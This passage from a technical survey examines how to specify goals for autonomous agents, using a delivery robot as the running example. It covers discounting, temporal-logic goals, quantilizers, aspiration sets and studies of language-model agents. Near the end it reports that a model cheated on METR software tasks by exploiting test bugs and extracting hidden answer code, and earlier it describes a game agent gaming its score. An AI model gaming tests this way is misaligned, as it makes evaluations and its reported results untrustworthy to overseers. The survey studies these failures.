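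Memory also lets a designer reward improvement. If the score is a whole percentage, a machine with 101 states can store the robot's record and give a reward of 1 whenever the robot beats it. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at 0 and jumps straight to 100 gets a total of 1, while a robot that gains one point a day for a hundred days gets almost 10. The best policy is therefore to improve by only one point a day, the smallest gain the scale allows. If the designer instead rewards each new record in proportion to the gain, the robot again does best by reaching 100 at once.

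### Goals with no deadline

A utility function that assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure exactly represents the goal expressed by a temporal formula such as ◇(parcel delivered). Reinforcement learning, however, usually maximises a discounted sum, which favours early delivery even though delivery at any time satisfies the formula.

Suppose the robot has two routes and gets a reward of 1 on arrival. The direct route delivers the parcel on the first day with probability 0.5 and otherwise never. The slow route has a 1% chance of delivering it each day for as long as the robot keeps trying, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. With γ = 0.9, and no discount on the first day, the expected rewards are:

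- direct route: 0.5
- slow route: 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

The robot takes the direct route, although the slow one is certain to achieve the goal eventually. With γ = 0.999, the slow route is worth about 0.91, so the robot takes it instead. But if the slow route's daily chance of success is 0.01% rather than 1%, its value falls back to about 0.09. A designer who does not know these probabilities cannot pick a discount factor that is safe in every case.

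Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that, for some environments, every discounted reward fails under some transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the entire history. Under those probabilities, the policy with the highest reward does not have the highest probability of reaching the goal. The same is true of safety conditions such as □(battery > 20%).

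Average rewards work for both kinds of condition. A reward machine can give a reward of 1 on every day after the parcel arrives and 0 before. The long-run average is then 1 on runs where the parcel arrives and 0 on the rest, so the expected average equals the probability of delivery.

This fails for □◇p, "p is true again and again", the formula for reactive maintenance. Suppose one charging station works every hundredth day, and another has a 0.5 probability of working every day and otherwise never works. The first satisfies "recharge again and again" with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. A reward of 1 for each recharge gives expected averages of 0.01 and 0.5 per day, which favours the second. Having the machine continue the reward for a hundred days after each recharge would correct this case, but a station that works every ten-thousandth day would still be ranked below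 the second. Alur and colleagues prove that no such machine is right for every environment.

They left open whether a designer could build a suitable machine for each particular set of states and actions without knowing the probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that this can be done for all ω-regular conditions using reward machines with average rewards, but not using average rewards without memory. The ω-regular conditions include all those expressible in linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of conditions on single paths, with operators such as ◇ and □, and others besides. The paper also gives a learning method that approaches the best policy in the limit.

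### Why learning guarantees fail

A designer who knows only that learning approaches the best policy in the limit does not know when to stop training. The usual stronger guarantee is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and can calculate in advance a number of steps after which the learned policy will be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The calculation may use the number of states and actions, but not the unknown transition probabilities.

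*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows why this is impossible for goals like ◇p. Its example amounts to a robot at a gate with two buzzers. Each press of the right buzzer has probability q of letting the robot inside for good, each press of the wrong one has the same probability of locking it out for good, and otherwise nothing happens. The robot can practise and start again, but it does not know q or which buzzer is right.

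A robot that always presses the right buzzer gets inside with probability 1. A single admission or lock-out during practice reveals which buzzer that is. Until then, the robot can only guess. The chance that N practice presses reveal nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, so to limit the probability of a wrong choice to δ, the robot needs at least:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 presses if p is 0.01 and 16,094 if p is 0.0001. As p approaches zero, the number grows without limit, so no number fixed in advance is enough.

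Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee if and only if its truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. "Deliver the parcel within 60 minutes" qualifies, but neither "deliver it eventually" nor "never let the battery fall to 20%" does. They also tested several published learning methods, which needed more samples as p fell. Alur and colleagues independently proved that reachability and safety goals have no PAC guarantee.

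Discounted rewards do have PAC guarantees. The discounted problem is easier to learn because discounting gives distant successes little weight, as the buzzer example shows. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for getting inside and p = 0.0001, always pressing the right buzzer has an expected value of only about 0.001. A robot that guesses wrong therefore loses almost nothing by this measure, even though it will be locked out for ever.

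A designer can also get a guarantee by knowing more about the environment. If p is at least 0.01, then 161 presses are enough in this example. Jakub Svoboda, Suguman Bansal and Krishnendu Chatterjee have worked on PAC guarantees for reachability that use the expected conditional distance, roughly the average length of a successful run. The right buzzer takes 1/p presses on average, so this length determines p. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) instead restricts the environments to those without maximal end components, which are regions where an agent can stay forever.

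### Formulas with degrees of truth

A specification can give graded values, as rewards do, and still have the structure of a logical formula. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) extends temporal logic so that a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each run. The designer supplies a discount function d that decreases over time. The value of "eventually p" is then d(i), where i is the first moment at which p is true. "Not" subtracts a value from 1, and "and" takes the lower of two values.

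Suppose one step is ten minutes and d(i) = 0.9ⁱ. The robot delivers parcel 7 at step 3, and its battery first falls to 20% at step 10. We can evaluate "parcel 7 is eventually delivered, and the battery always stays above 20%" in three stages:

1. The delivery part has the value 0.9³ = 0.729.
2. "Always above 20%" means "not eventually at 20% or below", so it has the value 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.651.
3. The whole formula has the lower value, 0.651.

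An ordinary formula would be false on this run. It would also be false if the battery failed at step 1, even though the new value would then be only 0.1. The delivery part alone can also express "the sooner the better" without a deadline, which a persistent goal could not.

Delivering the parcel at step 2 raises the first value to 0.81 but leaves the whole formula at 0.651, because "and" takes the lower value and the battery part is still lower. In a related logic, LTL[F], designers can add their own functions for combining values. With an equally weighted average, the earlier delivery raises the result from 0.69 to 0.73. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) contrasts this with its own approach, which builds the degrees into the logic so that designers need not supply functions. It also notes that the case for using the lower value as "and" has not been made explicit. *Reasoning about Quality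 and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) applies graded evaluation to strategic behaviour.

Assigning a value to each run gives a utility over histories in a more readable notation. The designer must still choose d, the way of combining values, and a rule for uncertain outcomes, such as maximising the expected value. The value of a run differs from a sum of rewards. For example, "Eventually a parcel is delivered" takes its value from the best moment on the run, so a second delivery adds nothing, whereas a reward for each delivery would count both.

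Discounting makes these formulas easier to learn from limited experience. With d(i) = 0.9ⁱ, events after step 44 can't change the value of the example formula by more than 0.01. Yang and colleagues list LTL-like logics with less demanding meanings as one way to avoid their result, though they don't settle whether many of them are learnable. Discounted formulas have the same drawback as discounted rewards. The robot still gives up a certain delivery for an even chance of a quick one, because with one step per day, the expected value of "the parcel is eventually delivered" is about 0.5 for the direct route and 0.09 for the slow one.

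## Choosing the form of an objective for an autonomous agent

"Deliver the parcels quickly" could mean that the robot should deliver them by noon, keep the mean delivery time under 40 minutes, or make that time as short as it can. Each reading needs a different kind of specification, and the operator may not have noticed that they differ. A designer can find out what the operator means by asking five questions about each requirement:

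1. Does it have an end? Delivering parcel 7 has one, but keeping the battery charged does not.
2. Is more always better, and up to what level? A shorter delivery time may always be better, while charge beyond what the afternoon needs may add nothing.
3. What may the agent give up for it? An operator might accept a slower round for the sake of one more parcel, but not a blocked fire exit.
4. How should uncertainty count? The operator may want a minimum chance of success or the best result on average.
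5. When may the agent stop or reconsider? It might do so at a fixed time, after certain events, or whenever it finds a better plan.

The answers about ends, amounts and trade-offs mostly determine the form:

| What the operator says | Form |
|---|---|
| It is finished once a condition is true | Achievement goal |
| A condition should go on holding | Maintenance goal |
| A quantity should reach a fixed level, and more adds nothing | Threshold goal |
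| The agent may not give it up for anything else | Constraint on plans |
| More is better, and the agent may trade it for other things | Utility term |

A requirement can have two of these forms at once. For example, a maintenance goal is also a constraint if the agent may never give it up. Any of the forms may also need details from the answers about uncertainty and stopping, such as a probability limit or a rule for dropping the goal.

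### A specification for the delivery robot

The operator's three instructions were to deliver ten parcels, keep the battery above 20% and minimise the mean delivery time. Suppose that the operator, when asked, adds the following. The round starts at 8:00 and ends at noon. Nine deliveries are much better than none. A plan should have at least a 95% chance of keeping the battery above 20%. The robot must never stop in front of a fire exit, and it needs a charge of 60% by 13:00 for the afternoon round, with no benefit from any more. The designer could then write:

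| Requirement | Form | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcels | Up to ten achievement goals | P-GOAL(parcel i is delivered by noon, the order stands and parcel i is in the current plan) |
| Protect the battery | Maintenance goal and constraint | P(□ battery > 20%) ≥ 0.95 for the round; if the level falls to 20%, recharge at once |
| Be ready for the afternoon | Threshold goal | Battery ≥ 60% at 13:00 |
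| Keep fire exits clear | Constraint | □¬(stopped in front of a fire exit) |
| Deliver quickly | Utility term | Maximise the expected value of −(t₁ + … + t₁₀)/10 |
| Reconsider | Rule for commitment | Make a new plan if nobody answers a door, a route closes, an order changes or the battery forecast worsens |

Here tᵢ is the number of minutes from 8:00 until parcel i arrives, or 240 if it does not arrive by noon. Plan B scores −30 and plan A scores −40. Plan C delivers nine parcels with a mean of 20 minutes, so it scores −(9 × 20 + 240)/10 = −42. These scores rank the plans in the operator's order of B, A, C. Counting the undelivered parcel as 240 minutes removes the advantage C had when the mean excluded that parcel, and it also determines how an undelivered parcel is weighed against minutes of delay.

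The robot first removes the plans that violate a constraint or miss the threshold. It then picks the remaining plan with the highest expected score and adopts that plan's deliveries as persistent goals. Each goal is relative to the plan, so the robot may drop it when one of the listed events leads to a new plan without that parcel. If the lift crushes parcel 7, the robot keeps the other nine goals. If no plan meets all the constraints, the robot should ask the operator.

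The battery limit can rule out a plan that the operator prefers. It allows the robot to use plan B if the chance of running the battery too low is 2%, but not if it is 10%. In the earlier example with a possible stall, B had the higher expected utility for the operator even at 10%. An operator who still has those preferences should loosen the limit or replace it with a penalty for stalling.

### Goal patterns in requirements engineering

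Software engineers face the same choice of form when they write down what a new system is for. KAOS, a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed from the early 1990s, sorts goals into patterns. The four that matter here are:

| Pattern | Typical formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | □(C → ◇T) | Whenever a parcel is on board, it eventually reaches its recipient |
| Maintain | □(C → □T) | Once the round starts, the battery stays above 20% |
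| Avoid | □(C → □¬T) | Once the round starts, the robot never blocks a fire exit |
| Optimise | None | Delivery times are short |

Achieve goals require some behaviours, Maintain and Avoid goals forbid others, and Optimise goals compare those that remain. Unlike BDI goals, these are statements about a whole system, which may include people, rather than about an agent's state of mind, so they have no rule for when an agent may drop them. An Achieve goal with a trigger also never finishes, because every new parcel creates a new obligation.

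*Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2004) adds measures of how well a system satisfies a goal. Its main example is the London Ambulance Service, whose goal is for an ambulance to reach every urgent incident within 14 minutes. The goal has a *quality variable*, here the response time, and *objective functions* that the system should maximise or minimise. One is the probability that the response time is at most 14 minutes, with a target of 95%. The temporal formula still defines the goal, and the numbers measure how often the system meets it.

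Equations connect a goal's variables to those of its subgoals. For example, response time is the time taken to mobilise an ambulance, plus its expected travel time, plus any delay on the way. Letier and van Lamsweerde used such equations to compare three designs, with plausible but invented figures for the parts:

| Share of responses | Target | Paper-based system | Automated call taking and allocation | Automated mobilisation as well |
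|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 8 minutes | 50% | 30% | 47% | 52% |
| Within 14 minutes | 95% | 84% | 93% | 95% |

Only the last design meets both targets. Its margin is thin, because its shares fall to 45% and 90% if three kinds of error, such as wrong information about which ambulances are free, become more common.

Letier and van Lamsweerde object to scoring goals with subjective numbers. If engineers give "fast mobilisation" a weight of 3 and "close mobilisation" a weight of 5, nobody can check those weights, even after the system is running, whereas a forecast that 95% of ambulances will arrive within 14 minutes can be checked. This is a reason to use measurable quantities, but choosing between a faster design and a cheaper one still requires weights, and they suggest adding methods for decisions with several criteria. Van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*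 presents a lighter quantitative technique that builds on qualitative ratings.

### How each form goes wrong

A persistent goal does not cover harm that occurs after the agent believes the goal is achieved. If the robot puts parcel 7 on a doorstep and believes it is delivered, the goal ends, and the robot has no goal to protect the parcel if it starts to rain a minute later. The designer could add "keep the parcel dry until the recipient takes it", but each addition covers only a harm that the designer thought of.

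An objective based on a threshold gives an agent no reason to do more than meet the threshold. Once a call has waited 14 minutes, sending an ambulance can no longer improve the share of responses within 14 minutes, so a dispatcher that maximised only this share would serve newer calls and leave the old one waiting. Letier and van Lamsweerde also define a variable for incidents that no ambulance ever reaches. This would capture the worst cases, but it does not distinguish a wait of 15 minutes from one of three hours. They mention minimising the average response time as an alternative, which would take every minute of delay into account.

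A constraint can be too strict, so that no plan meets it, and it offers no protection against anything it leaves out.

A utility term is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wants. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It got its highest scores by circling in one spot to hit the same boost again and again, and never finished the race. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy can come apart from its purpose, under the name of Goodhart's law. For the robot, they might look like this:

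- *Regressional*: the route with the best recorded time is partly good and partly lucky, so it will probably take longer next time.
- *Causal*: short stops go with satisfied customers because the customers were at home. Cutting stops short does not bring anyone home.
- *Extremal*: faster rounds please everyone until the robot races through corridors full of people.
- *Adversarial*: someone whose pay depends on the measure marks parcels as delivered before they arrive.

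These failures start to appear in roughly this order as optimisation becomes more powerful, so testing a weak agent may not reveal how a stronger one will fail with the same proxy.

### When a bounded goal leads to unbounded effort

Whether a goal that the agent can finish avoids these extremes depends on how the agent handles uncertainty. Suppose the robot's only aim is to maximise the probability that all ten parcels reach the right place, and that this probability is 0.99 when it finishes its round. Each round of checks finds and corrects half of any remaining errors, so the probability rises to 0.995, then 0.9975, and so on. The probability never reaches 1, so the robot always has a reason to check again. If better cameras or a second robot would help, it has a reason to acquire those too.

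The designer can keep the robot from checking endlessly by subtracting utility for effort. If success is worth 10 and each round of checks subtracts 0.01, the first four rounds raise expected utility by 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625 before the subtraction, so the robot should stop after three. The designer can also set a threshold on the probability of success. If that probability must be at least 0.995, the robot stops after one round.

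A robot with a persistent goal must also keep that goal while any doubt about success remains, but the definition does not require it to check again. Most BDI programs would record "delivered" after a sensor reading and drop the goal.

### Quantilizers

Some researchers want to limit how hard an agent optimises, so that it is less likely to find the extreme cases where a proxy fails. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method for this called *quantilization*. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

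A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of actions that the designer trusts, such as what people do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. Carey's definition allows any q above 0 and up to 1. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-ranked action.

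Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 rounds by human couriers, and the proxy is the number of minutes saved. In the ten fastest rounds, the courier left every parcel in the lobby. Each of these rounds saved 30 minutes but caused complaints that harmed the firm as much as losing 50 minutes would. The next 90 rounds saved 18 minutes each, the next 400 saved 12, and the last 500 saved 5, all without complaints.

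| Method | Average proxy score | Chance of a lobby round | Average after the cost of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate (q = 1) | 9.2 | 1% | 8.7 |
| q = 0.5 | 13.4 | 2% | 12.4 |
| q = 0.1 | 19.2 | 10% | 14.2 |
| q = 0.01 | 30 | 100% | −20 |
| Maximise | 30 | 100% | −20 |

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 does best here. In general, a quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the hidden costs average k in the base distribution, and there are no hidden benefits, then:

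true performance ≥ average proxy score − k/q

In the example, k is 1% of 50, or 0.5. With q = 0.1, the guarantee is 19.2 − 5 = 14.2, which is exactly what the quantilizer gets.

Carey extends the guarantee to cases where hidden benefits have a known upper limit. The limit matters because, without it, large hidden benefits in some rounds could offset large hidden harms in others. The couriers' average could then look acceptable, yet the quantilizer might pick mostly the harmful rounds. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximising.

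Carey also tested the method in three simulated environments with misleading proxies: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Quantilizers beat agents that maximised the proxy in all three. Compared with imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, so the method's best result against imitation came in an environment without the guarantee. Training may explain part of this gap between theory and results, since the agents learned only an approximation of the right distribution from a limited number of demonstrations.

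*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. If the couriers never found a good route, the quantilizer cannot find it either. The bound weakens when an agent quantilizes step by step. With q = 0.1 at each step, a harmful sequence of three actions could become up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. The designer can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but that requires a base distribution of whole plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses, so limiting optimisation in this way does not by itself resolve the worry that agents will tend to seek power.

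### Aspiration-based agents

Another approach drops the instruction to maximise altogether. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the agent several measured quantities and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called an *aspiration set*. In their example, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most €1 each. If o, a and c are the numbers of oranges and apples and the total cost, the set is:

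o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, c ≤ o + a = 10

The agent never combines the quantities into one score, and going further in any direction does not count as better.

The agent updates its aspiration after each step so that it still meets its original one. The method is simple when there is one quantity with one target value. Suppose the robot's expected delivery time could be anywhere from 20 to 60 minutes, depending on its policy, and its aspiration is 30, a quarter of the way up that range. It then learns whether traffic is light or heavy, which are equally likely. The range is 10 to 30 minutes in light traffic and 30 to 90 in heavy traffic. The robot keeps its aspiration a quarter of the way up, so it aims for 15 minutes in light traffic or 45 in heavy traffic. These average 30 minutes, the original aspiration.

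Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm always meets an achievable aspiration. The proof assumes an accurate model of an environment with finitely many states, none of which the agent can visit twice. Usually many policies meet the same aspiration, so the agent can pick the more cautious ones.

However, the guarantee covers only averages. The robot above never takes 30 minutes, and the fruit buyer could toss a coin and buy either 20 pieces or none, which averages ten. A designer who needs every run to be acceptable must add a constraint on single runs or a measure of variation. The method also protects only what the designer measures, and whoever writes the aspiration set must choose the trade-offs beforehand.

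Aspirations help with the robot that never stops checking. If it aspires to a success probability between 0.99 and 0.995, further checks bring it no closer to its aim once it reaches that range. But if it then has to pick the safest of the acceptable policies, it is maximising again.

Limiting how strongly an agent optimises its objective may also make it less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that this restricts the agent's planning everywhere, even where the proxy objective works well, and is probably not worth the loss in performance. It describes another option, short-sighted training, in which the developer rewards each step according to whether an overseer approves of it and does not update the agent on later outcomes. The agent then has no incentive to learn plans whose benefit appears only after many steps, but the overseer has to recognise good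 steps before their outcomes are known.

### Language-model agents with balancing objectives

The agents in the previous subsections have explicit goals or scores. Developers usually instruct a language-model agent in ordinary sentences, so it is an open question whether such an agent will treat a bounded objective as bounded. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four tasks. Each model played each task ten times for 100 steps. At every step it saw the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

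| Task | Good behaviour | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows | Large, steady harvests | GPT-4o mini often harvested too little, in repeating cycles; Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much |
| Keep one bodily level near a target | Consume only when the level is low | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two levels near their targets | The same for each level | Both models sometimes drove one level far above its target |
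| Build up two totals with diminishing returns | Keep the totals about equal | Both models tended to build up one total and neglect the other |

In one run of the third task, GPT-4o mini handled both levels sensibly for a few steps and then consumed more and more of one resource. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units per step, and that resource's level was 10,984 above its target of 100. Each unit consumed earned a reward of 1, but each unit above the target incurred a penalty of 10, so the model gained 325 at that step and lost about 110,000.

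In the last task, the models had ten units to divide at every step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits but gave all ten units to the first objective from step 11 onwards. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. The model earned about 254 from its harvests but lost about 21,400 in penalties for imbalance. An even split would have earned about 337 with almost no penalty. Performance improved when Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a sentence to the prompt saying that it is beneficial to balance the totals, but failures still occurred. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini gave everything to one objective from step 6.

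Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures resemble runaway optimisation, and suggest several explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers, fall back on maximising when unsure, or have learned this behaviour from training on weighted sums, which often favour putting everything into one objective. Long, repetitive tasks may also shift a model's internal state. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. *UltraHorizon* (2025) lends some support to the first. It found that agents on long exploration tasks become locked into early patterns, and that the range of likely outputs narrowed during the task in GLM-4.5, the model it measured.

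The design also limits what we can conclude about the form of an objective. All four prompts included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", so none stated a plain maintenance goal, although the prompts for one level and for two levels mentioned a range within which deviations had no penalty. Some runs succeeded throughout, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose report only selected runs and no overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A better test would give current models the same task in two wordings, "keep the level near 100" and "get the highest reward", and count the failures under each.

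### Open-ended tasks, stopping and cheating

Open-ended instructions cause problems other than runaway growth. In *MerchantBench* (2026), agents ran a simulated online shop, aiming to increase its net assets, and did much worse than human operators. Some gradually stopped intervening in the shop, while others stayed active but drifted from the objective or kept to policies that were not working. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent allowed to set its own goals kept generating the same tasks, and its behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

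Agents also misjudge when to stop. *SimulCost* (2026) asked models to find settings for physics simulations and told them that every attempt added to the computation used. Some found an adequate solution early but kept looking for the "optimal" one. Others accepted the first result that looked stable and missed solutions that needed less computation. *BixBench3* (2026) tested agents on long research tasks in computational biology and had a language model label their mistakes. Stopping too early was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring group of attempts as overall, and repeating the same failed step was about 2.2 times as common. Of the 65 attempts in the highest-scoring group, one stopped too early and none got stuck repeating a failed step. These are associations, and a weaker model might make both mistakes because it finds the task hard.

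A task with a clear end can still have a faulty measure of success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts such attempts:

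| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Their spread shows how far a score can diverge from performance on the intended task, even when the task is bounded. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so designers have reason to state what the agent may not do as well as what counts as finished.

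### Instructions in ordinary language

"Book the flight" resembles an achievement goal, and "grow the shop's net assets" resembles a utility function, but mostly in wording. A sentence in a prompt does not make a model keep a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, and it does not supply the weights and probabilities that expected utility needs. Those come from the model's training and the rest of the prompt. For example, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) placed agents in a long grid game and found that they traded off finishing the game, using fewer steps and avoiding penalties, although nobody had told them to optimise efficiency or score and no operator had chosen how much weight each aim should get.

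*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation treat rules that should be absolute as weights to trade off. This is true of a rule that appears only as a penalty in a score, because a large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty, but not of a filter that removes forbidden actions before the optimiser ranks the rest. A rule in a prompt is neither a penalty nor a filter, and the model may or may not follow it. Designers can enforce some rules in ordinary software instead. In BioBlue, the program rejected any reply that used more than ten units in a step and asked the model again, so the limit always held. The instruction to balance the two totals appeared only in the prompt and the rewards, and the models often failed to follow it.

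Ordinary instructions also leave out how a subgoal depends on the main goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *goal drift*, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. For example, an agent that has to combine several facts might keep searching for one of them after the search has stopped being useful. The relativised persistent goal was designed for this dependence, because it allows the agent to drop a subgoal once it believes the reason for it has lapsed. A developer could have a program store each subgoal with its reason and regularly ask the model whether the reason still holds, though the program would still rely on the model's judgement.
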